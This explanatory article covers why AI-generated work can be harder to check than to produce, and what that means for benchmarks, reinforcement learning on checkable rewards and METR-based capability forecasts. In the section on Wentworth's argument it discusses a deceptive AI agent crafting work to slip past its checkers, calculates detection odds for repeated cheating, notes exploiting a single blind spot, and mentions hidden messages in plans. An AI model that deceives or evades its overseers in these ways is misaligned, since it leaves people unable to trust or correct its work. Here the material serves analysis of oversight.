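# Why AI-generated work can be harder to check than to produce, and what this does to forecasts of AI progress

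## Producing work and checking it: the basic terms

A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only seconds to check, because the checker just has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from one to nine once. Dietary advice can be harder to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of telling people to eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can say that in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

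AI systems now produce programs, mathematical proofs, data analyses and whole research papers in large quantities, usually much faster than a person could. Somebody then has to find out whether the results are right, and the effort this takes varies enormously from one kind of work to another. Developers do much of their training on work that a program can check, and most of the well-known measurements of AI progress use such work too. A forecast of what AI will be able to do may therefore rest on evidence from tasks that are easy to check, even when the forecast is about tasks that are hard to check.

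Generation means producing a candidate piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a research claim. Verification, or checking, means establishing whether the candidate is correct or good enough for its purpose. A checker is the person, experiment or software that does the verifying. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in AI training, describes several kinds. Some extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. Others run a program against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof through software that confirms each step. Still others are AI models that read the work and give a verdict.

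An asymmetry of verification is a difference in how much time, effort or money generation and verification take. Wei uses the term mostly for cases like the sudoku, where verification is easier, but generation can also be the easier of the two. A task is easy to check if a checker can judge its results quickly, cheaply and with little dispute, and hard to check if judging them requires an expert, a long wait or expensive experiments.

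Ground truth is the fact the checker is trying to establish, such as whether a program works on every input it will meet or whether a diet helps. Checkers seldom have direct access to it, so they use a stand-in (an answer key, a few dozen tests, a reviewer's opinion), which can differ from the truth. A false acceptance happens when the checker accepts work that is wrong, as when a program passes all its tests and then crashes on February 29, a date nobody thought to test. A false rejection happens when the checker rejects work that is right. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares answers character by character and so may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

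The false acceptance rate, $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})$, is the share of wrong work that passes the check. The false rejection rate, $P(\text{fail} \mid \text{right})$, is the share of correct work that fails it. Either rate is nearly useless on its own, since a checker that passes everything has a false rejection rate of zero but also accepts all wrong work.

Many ordinary checks are better at showing that work is wrong than that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that people write by hand to catch errors. These usually test necessary conditions, which must hold if the work is right but can also hold when it is wrong. Failing one is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but passing them all shows only that the work has none of the faults somebody thought to look for.

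### Three things that "checking" can mean

The word "checking" is ambiguous, partly because it covers three separate questions: whether the work meets its specification, whether the specification is the right one, and whether the result is worth having.

A real test task illustrates the difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the collection kept by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The task takes a skilled person about eight hours. It starts with a backtesting tool, a program that replays trades on past market data. The goal is to make the tool thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors, while preserving everything it does.

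A script can check, without human help, whether a new version meets that specification. It feeds the same data to the old and new versions, compares their outputs and times both.

Suppose the old tool had a bug that overstated profits. The new version reproduces the bug, as the specification requires, so it passes the script's check. Somebody would have to know what the traders wanted from the tool to notice the error. Software engineers call checking that a program meets its specification "verification", and checking that it does what its users need "validation". Writers on AI tend to use "verification" for both, which hides the difference.

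The tool could also be fast, faithful and free of bugs, and still be a waste of eight hours, because the traders only ever ran it overnight and nobody was waiting for the answer. In research, the most important question is often whether a result is worth having, and that is the question a script is least able to settle. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Reaching that verdict took people who design such tests for a living, and other experts might disagree with it.

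To check a sudoku, we only need to ask whether the solution meets the specification, because the puzzle's rules settle the other questions. For the diet, we also have to ask how to measure health, whose health to measure, and whether the improvement is large enough to justify the change in eating.

What counts as a false acceptance depends on what the checker was supposed to check. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker is right to pass a correct final answer reached through faulty steps if the designer cares only about the answer. Passing it is a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

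### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, consists of tasks from large open-source projects such as the plotting library matplotlib. According to Kwa and colleagues, its makers filtered the tasks so that each was well specified and a program could check the result. This makes scores easy to produce and compare, but it also excludes the vaguer part of a programmer's work. Wei thinks virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have answers that everyone agrees on and that can be checked quickly and in bulk, and that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Once the best models solve nearly every task, a benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. Makers of new benchmarks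 often respond by picking tasks that current models fail, which, as Kwa and colleagues note, biases the comparison with humans.

### Training on automatic checks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a second model, which developers had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces this second model with a check on whether the answer is correct. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model receives a question and writes several candidate answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior,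 to make the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, and repeats the process with another question. One popular version, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing answer is 0.25 below. The procedure scales these differences and uses them to set how strongly it makes each answer more or less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there are no differences, and the model learns nothing from that question.

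This kind of training took over quickly. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, described it as the major new stage that developers had added to model training that year. He writes elsewhere that it lets a model practice a task if the model can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Programming exercises and mathematics problems with known answers meet these conditions. The diet doesn't, because one attempt takes years. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that even when verifiable rewards work well, they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that developers still need human preferences for subjective tasks. The training process also cannot distinguish a deserved pass from a false acceptance, and Gupta and Joshi note that it strengthens both.

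### Time horizons

Benchmark scores are hard to interpret on their own, since 60% on one set of tasks may be more impressive than 90% on another. The time horizon is METR's attempt at a more intuitive unit. METR times skilled professionals on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. The original tasks ranged from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, through a nine-minute bug fix in the input to a molecular simulation, to the eight-hour backtesting job and a few longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and around 110 minutes for o3 (2025), with a doubling about every seven months in between. The pace seems to have picked up since, and Newsroom America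 gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

People misread this number often enough that METR has published corrections. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often need much less time. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes,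 and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The number also depends on the kind of work measured. METR's original tasks are self-contained, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can evaluate. Among the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

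### Forecasts, and what they assume

A capability forecast extends a measured trend to the date when AI could do a specified piece of work. Kwa and colleagues chose software work that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Getting from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. At seven months each, that is nearly four years, which puts the date in early 2029. Allowing for uncertainty, their range was mid-2028 to mid-2031. If each doubling took four months instead, the total would be about 26 months and the date would be mid-2027.

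The most obvious way for such a forecast to fail is for the trend to change speed, and this has happened. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a prediction made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for some acceleration. By early March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

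A forecast can also fail even if the trend continues, because the work it names differs from the work used to measure the trend. Month-long software projects tend to differ from eight-hour programming tasks in more than length, since they often involve other people, changing goals and results that no script can score. The measured tasks may also overstate the models' ability. METR points out that any task a program can grade automatically can also serve as a training exercise, so models get heavy practice on tasks that resemble the test and perhaps much less on the rest of the job.

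Data on how fast AI is improving shows some sign of this. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of capability and found it in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy and where developers have focused their training. Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much, though it may also have done so without anyone having a good way to measure it. It is unclear what the measured trends imply about these other tasks, because skill that a model gains on checkable problems might carry over to them fully, late, or only in part. Each possibility would give a different date for when AI can do a particular piece of work.

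## When checking is harder than producing

People who delegate work usually count on being able to tell whether it was done right. Sometimes this is very easy. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can multiply a proposed pair and compare the result in a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. Checking is not always easier than producing, although examples like this lead many people to expect it to be. If it were, the growing volume of AI-generated work would be much less of a problem.

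### P versus NP

The expectation has a precise form in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the computing they require grows with the length $n$ of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some program can answer every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is in NP if every case with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check within the same kind of time limit. Deciding whether a sudoku of any size has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is a certificate.

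Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Nobody has settled whether every problem in NP is also in P, which is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but no program can always find quickly.

Even then, the theory guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If a large sudoku has no solution, there may be no short proof of that, and a checker might have to rule out an enormous number of grids.

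### Tasks on both sides of the line

Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking compares with the effort of producing. Some tasks are easier to check, such as sudoku or writing the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The BrowseComp benchmark also belongs in this class. Answering its questions about obscure facts can mean browsing hundreds of websites, while checking a proposed answer mostly means looking it up and comparing it with the clues. Other tasks take about equal effort both ways. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing script closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing a new one. Wei's examples of work that is harder to check are essays full of factual statements and many scientific hypotheses,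 such as the one about the bison diet.

The same work can be easy to check for one property and very hard to check for another. A layperson can see that the photos on Instagram load, but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

Preparation can also move a task into a class that is easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming exercise. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but somebody still has to look up the obscure players. The preparation costs money once and then serves every later attempt at the same problem, so it is worth paying for if a model will attempt an exercise a million times, but not if a company needs a report only once.

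For essays, Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured both costs in money by having AI models write false articles and an AI agent with web search fact-check them. With the two cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check, a ratio well over 100. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the average checking cost. The ratio was lower for articles written by more expensive models, so it partly reflects what companies charge, and we shouldn't expect a fixed multiple. The checking cost also doesn't show whether the agent's verdict was correct.

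Ordinary, honest work can also cost more to check than to produce. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote clinical notes for 250 patient encounters for \$2.50, and an AI judge checked them for \$26.78, or 91% of the total. The researchers then had small models write the notes on local devices and sent only 62 difficult encounters to GPT-4.1. This cut the cost of generation to \$0.73, but the cost of checking rose to \$50.31 because each round of revision needs a new check. The gap was much smaller for *SLS-Bench* (2026), a set of synthetic incident logs from computer systems, where checking cost around twice as much as generating.

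The effort needed to check an answer varies a good deal even within one science. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tasks on DNA sequences. A checker can confirm the complement of a strand letter by letter. A proposed reading frame, the stretch that a cell could translate into a protein, may meet several easily checked conditions and fail only on a longer scan. The models almost never produced a correct reading frame, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones to some degree. So the common intuition that checking is easier than producing holds for reading frames, even though they are not especially easy to check.

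### Wentworth's argument and the replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people draw the wrong lesson from P versus NP. According to Wentworth, the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from experience with problems in NP, which computer scientists define as problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. One problem outside NP is enough to disprove the general claim, and Wentworth picks the question of whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether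 it halts.

Several commenters objected that the example changes the problem halfway through. In the theory of NP, producing means solving a problem someone else has set. In Wentworth's example, the producer can write any halting program, while the checker has to handle every program anyone might write. If the checker only has to judge the program that prints one word, its job is trivial too.

Another commenter offered a better example, which uses the same arithmetic as Cook's. Multiplying two large primes instantly produces a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two, but if the producer also sends the primes, the check takes a split second. The number is easy to check when evidence comes with it, and the person who ordered it can insist on that evidence. In a related reply, a commenter proposed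 a general policy of demanding a proof that the program halts and sending back any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

The longest exchange in the comments was about whether such a policy works in practice. It began with everyday cases. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Borderline cases can be hard to judge, but they can often be avoided. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a precision instrument, because they can ask for a taller pile.

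A defender of Wentworth's position replied that this fails against a producer who is trying to deceive. Such a producer would look for work that seems clearly fine to the checker, who would then never think of sending it back. On this view, reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence.

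The other side answered that by this standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, which is much less than certainty. Even a weak check can provide that chance if an AI agent cheats repeatedly. If the check has a 20% chance of catching each act of cheating, an agent that cheats ten times escapes with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A mediocre check is therefore good enough if users can replace or retrain the agent once they catch it, and can live with the damage done before then. However, the calculation assumes that the ten chances of detection are independent, and an agent that has found one blind spot can use it ten times. A mediocre check is also inadequate where a single missed flaw would do irreversible harm.

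A second AI can also change the checker's task from finding flaws to confirming them. The same commenter argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike likewise says that judging whether something an AI has flagged is really a bug takes much less effort than finding it. Someone in the thread objected that people could keep fixing reported problems indefinitely without ever having good reason to believe that none are left.

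The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. One side argued that if people cannot recognize some flaws even when somebody points them out, they would mostly miss them, so the lack of known examples proves little. The other side replied that one could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only specialists can confirm, and could look in fields where the truth eventually comes out. In software, for example, people can settle a dispute about a vulnerability by carrying out the attack. The commenter had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them. This is good evidence about short programs but weaker evidence about arguments in philosophy or policy, which have no equivalent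 test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is similarly more optimistic about automating AI safety research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods than about automating conceptual work.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between "there is" and "for all" claims. One failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but to show that it has none, a checker must establish that it gives the right result on every input. Even a program that just adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take around $10^{22}$ years.

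The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, quotes this to dispute a conclusion programmers often draw from it, that reasoning informally about code matters more than testing it. The remark's logic still holds despite that objection, but it also applies to reading code, because a person who reads through a program and sees nothing wrong has not covered every input either.

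A mathematical proof can cover every case without trying each one, because it reasons about all inputs at once. Another way to cover every case is to restrict what the producer can submit. Users can hide harmful code in HTML, the language of web pages, and detecting every such trick is difficult. Many websites therefore let users post only in a simple formatting language that leaves much less room for such tricks. Programmers do something similar when they stick to techniques they understand well. This is one reason writing secure software can be easier than checking somebody else's, since a checker has to deal with whatever techniques the writer chose.

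Some questions are hard to settle with either method. One of Wentworth's commenters gave the example of whether a plan is free of hidden messages. Even when the checker has the complete plan and it contains no hidden messages, the checker has no easy way to confirm that.

### What makes a check expensive

Hidden defects take a lot of effort to find, even when they are accidental, because the checker has to look everywhere for a single mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

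Checking is even harder for someone who doesn't know the field, because they don't know where to look. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth claims that this problem affects almost everything people buy, and that researching any object in the house in depth will usually reveal faults that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same of AI work that people can't judge, and attributes the opposing view, that checking is generally easy, to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. One commenter reported that studying popular products closely mostly turned up clever design choices, and pointed out that a buyer with limited time can still make a good purchase without finding the best one.

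"Checking is easy" and "checking is easier than producing" are different claims, and the household examples are relevant only to the first. Somebody who can't tell a good refrigerator from a mediocre one would have even more trouble building one. A company that gives its work to AI may find the work easier to check than to do, but still be unable to check it well enough.

Work is even harder to check when its requirements are unstated, because the checker has to figure out what it was for. Wentworth asks how a buyer would confirm that a refrigerator is the best one for their long-term values. Even a purported mathematical proof wouldn't help, because it would rest on assumptions about those values that the buyer can't confirm. Similarly, a client who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor could in principle use formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a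 precise specification. But Wentworth expects writing the specification to take at least as much work as writing the program, and many clients don't know exactly what they want until they have used the result.

Sometimes evidence that work is flawed comes late or doesn't show who was at fault. Wentworth describes a company where a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product launches and fails, a worker who built one backup connector still can't tell whether it was the problem, because finding out would be a large project of its own. Readers of a research paper may never get the evidence they need. They can look for made-up data or dubious statistics in a biology paper, but a paper that passes these checks can still be wrong about the biology, and only further experiments would show it.

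Fluent presentation also makes work harder to check, because it removes clues that checkers used to rely on. The software researcher Martin Monperrus writes that plausible-looking code from AI assistants is harder to review than code that is obviously wrong. Cunningham (2025) gives a small model of why in *LLM verification*. Readers care about the quality $q$ of a document, but at first they see only $s = q + p$, where $p$ is polish, such as correct spelling and the idioms of the field. As long as better authors also write more polished documents, $s$ is a good guide to $q$. When language models make polish easy to produce, everybody's $p$ is high and $s$ becomes a worse guide. Readers then have to examine the content itself or rely on something else, such as the author's reputation.

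### Whether better AI closes the gap

AI models are getting better at both producing work and checking it, but Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that better models alone won't make checking as easy as producing. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers from being written. AI has reduced the expertise and time needed, but a reviewer checking whether a paper's claims are valid still has to find the evidence for each one, recover assumptions the author left unstated, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Every later reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work.

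Ma gives two reasons why progress in AI doesn't fix this. First, even if the best models become reliable, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) can keep using worse ones, because they profit from anything that gets past reviewers. Second, better generation lets one person produce many more papers with little extra effort, whereas someone has to apply better checking methods to each paper separately.

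The paper-mill argument is convincing, but the one about scale needs some care. Generating a paper also takes effort each time, and AI checkers can work on many papers at once, just as AI writers can. The lasting difference is that the producer decides how many papers to send out. If a producer sends a thousand, a journal has to put some effort into each, even if it rejects nearly all of them. If checking a paper takes a hundred times as much effort as writing it, reducing both tenfold doesn't change that ratio.

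Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar idea into a model of the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long feedback takes to arrive. They use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to check. Early commercial uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were relatively safe because users could judge the output in seconds. The paper calls work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". Competition gives firms a reason to deploy AI there anyway, because they keep the savings while much of the damage from errors falls on others.

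They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, and firms automate routine work first. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, according to research the economists cite. That fits the prediction about junior jobs, but it doesn't yet show that firms are running short of people who can check work.

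The economists' conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification needs human time. They consider having AI check AI, but call it a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Human code review worked when author and reviewer moved at similar speeds, but when AI writes the code, Monperrus thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to review it too. Who is right depends on how often AI checkers are wrong and whether they make the same mistakes as the models they check.

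AI checking can be very cheap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, to grade 200 mathematical proofs eight times each. Direct grading cost \$30 in total, or about 2 cents per reading. A more thorough method, which rewrites a proof as separate blocks and checks each block, cost \$264, or about 17 cents per reading. Both prices are far below what a human mathematician would charge. More thorough checking also multiplies the cost of using AI agents to write software. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step of an agent's work raised the total cost to between two and four times that of running the agent unchecked. Checking only selected steps kept the total close to the unchecked cost if the checks were rare or saved the agent enough wasted work.

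Cunningham is optimistic and argues that language models will bring the largest benefits where checking now takes a lot of effort, such as judging the quality of an academic paper or whether code meets its specification. They may even be better at refereeing papers than at writing them. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a machine-verified checklist showing, for example, that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. An unknown researcher with a good result would then depend less on reputation. Cunningham also advises people to ask a model for both an answer and a way to verify it.

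One of Cunningham's models shows why making work easier to check is more valuable when work is easy to produce. Somebody has $n$ ideas and can learn the value of any one of them at a cost $c$. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea is worth at least some threshold $\sigma$. At this threshold, the expected gain from one more check equals its cost, so $E[(X-\sigma)^+] = c$, where $X$ is the value of an unchecked idea and the superscript plus means that the gain is zero when $X$ is below $\sigma$. If $F(t)$ is the probability that an idea is worth $t$ or less, the expected payoff of the search is $\int_0^{\sigma} (1 - F(t)^n)\,dt$.

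Suppose the values of ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If checking an idea takes effort worth 0.125, the threshold is 0.5. One idea is worth 0.375 on average after subtracting that effort, and ten ideas are worth 0.50. A thousand ideas are still worth only 0.50, because further checking isn't worth the effort. If a check takes effort worth only 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.8, one idea is worth 0.48, and ten are worth 0.79. Extra ideas add much more value when checking is easier, but for any given level of effort per check, the total value has a limit, however many ideas there are.

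*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper about discovery through AI, shows that a fixed budget leads to a similar result. When verification is much more expensive than generation, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much a system can verify. GPT-4.1's clinical notes each cost 1 cent to write and about 10.7 cents to check, so \$100 would pay for roughly 850 checked notes. Making generation free would raise that to about 930, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to about 1,570.

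Cunningham and Ma differ about how much easier AI will make checking, but both want the evidence to come with the work, as when a producer sends two primes along with their product. Ma proposes "blueprints", in which authors lay out their claims, evidence and assumptions as a graph, so that a reviewer can examine one link at a time. The author would organize the argument once, which would save effort for every later checker. Ma has built a prototype but describes the savings as a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested, and notes that a determined cheat could fabricate a plausible blueprint just as easily as a plausible paper.

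How much this helps depends on whether the evidence already exists. Cunningham separates properties that human judgment settles, such as whether a text is readable, from properties that depend on facts in the outside world, which remain hard to verify. AI can make it much easier to check whether a paper's citations exist, whether its calculations are right, and whether its conclusions follow from its data. But somebody still has to collect any data that don't exist yet. An AI reviewer could read every published study on bison and broccoli in an afternoon, but if none of them followed people on the diet for long enough, answering the question would still take a new study lasting years.

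## What a passed check shows when the checker can be wrong

A pass proves that work is right only if the checker never accepts wrong work, and few checkers are that good. Otherwise, a pass is only evidence. Its strength depends on the checker's error rates, what share of the work was right before checking, how many attempts the producer made, and how much of the work the checker examined.

### A single check

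Suppose an AI model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A checker passes 95% of the right answers, which is 570, and 20% of the wrong ones, which is 80. Of the 650 answers that pass, 570 are right, so an answer that passes has about an 88% chance of being right.

On harder questions, the same model might get only 300 out of 1,000 right. The checker then passes 285 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so an answer that passes has only a 67% chance of being right. The checker's error rates are the same as before, but more of the answers it checks are wrong.

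Both results follow from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that pass, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The rule is easier to use with odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$. Here $t/f$ is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so starting odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) become about 7.1 to 1 (88%). For someone relying on a pass, false acceptances usually matter more than false rejections. Halving the false acceptance rate to 10% would raise the probability from 88% to 93%, while eliminating false rejections would add less than one percentage point.

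Real checkers differ widely in how often they reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones. An AI model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A pass from that model multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 2.5, which would raise confidence from 60% to 79%, or from 30% to 52%.

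Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a thousand graded olympiad solutions, using 12 differently worded instructions. Stricter instructions made the model accept fewer incorrect proofs but reject more correct ones. Combining instructions brought both error rates to 14%. At those rates, a pass raises confidence that a proof is correct from 60% to 90%.

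A checker's error rates can also change with the producer, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which works without an answer key, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. If it also passed 95% of the strong model's right answers, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 1.14. For a model that is right 80% of the time, that would raise confidence to only 82%. Anyone who relied on the error rates measured on the weak model would trust the checker far too much when using it on the strong one.

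### Repeated attempts

Because AI makes work easy to produce, users often let a model keep trying until something passes. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the checker passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 1.9% chance (2% of 95%) of producing a wrong one that passes. Otherwise the checker rejects the answer and the model starts over. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 5/(5 + 1.9), or 72%. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but they don't change this probability.

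Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula for the probability $S_N$ of ending up with a right answer after up to $N$ attempts. If $a$ is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted at all, then

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The expression in parentheses is the chance that anything passes, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right. The result is the same whether the user takes the first answer that passes or picks at random among all that do. With $a = 0.05$ and $s = 0.069$, the outcomes are:

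| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 28% | 0.1% |

With 100 attempts, the model almost certainly produces at least one right answer, but the user still gets a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. Users can also miss right answers when they take a model's most common answer instead of using a separate checker. Iyengar reports that on a set of mathematics problems, this method stayed near 43% accuracy for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though 98% of the problems had at least one right answer among the attempts.

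When a checker rejects right answers, the model needs more attempts to get one accepted. If the checker also accepts some wrong answers, these false rejections lower the share of accepted answers that are right. If the checker in the table rejected half of all right answers, only 57% of the answers it accepted would be right, however long the model kept trying.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for AI-written programs. Their checker was the tests supplied with two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used much larger sets of tests for the same exercises to approximate whether a program was actually correct. One exercise asked for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because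 the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger sets. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share of first attempts that GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, got right, so no number of retries would have let them catch up. Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that tests catch a larger share of weaker models' wrong programs than of stronger models'. But weaker models write so many more wrong programs that a larger share of their passing programs is still wrong.

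The calculation in the table treats all questions as equally hard, which makes retrying look better than it is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the mathematics problems in Iyengar's data 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

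Stroebl and colleagues model how differences in task difficulty affect the value of a passed check, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and an attempt at one succeeds 87% of the time. The rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard, so a program that passes on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%.

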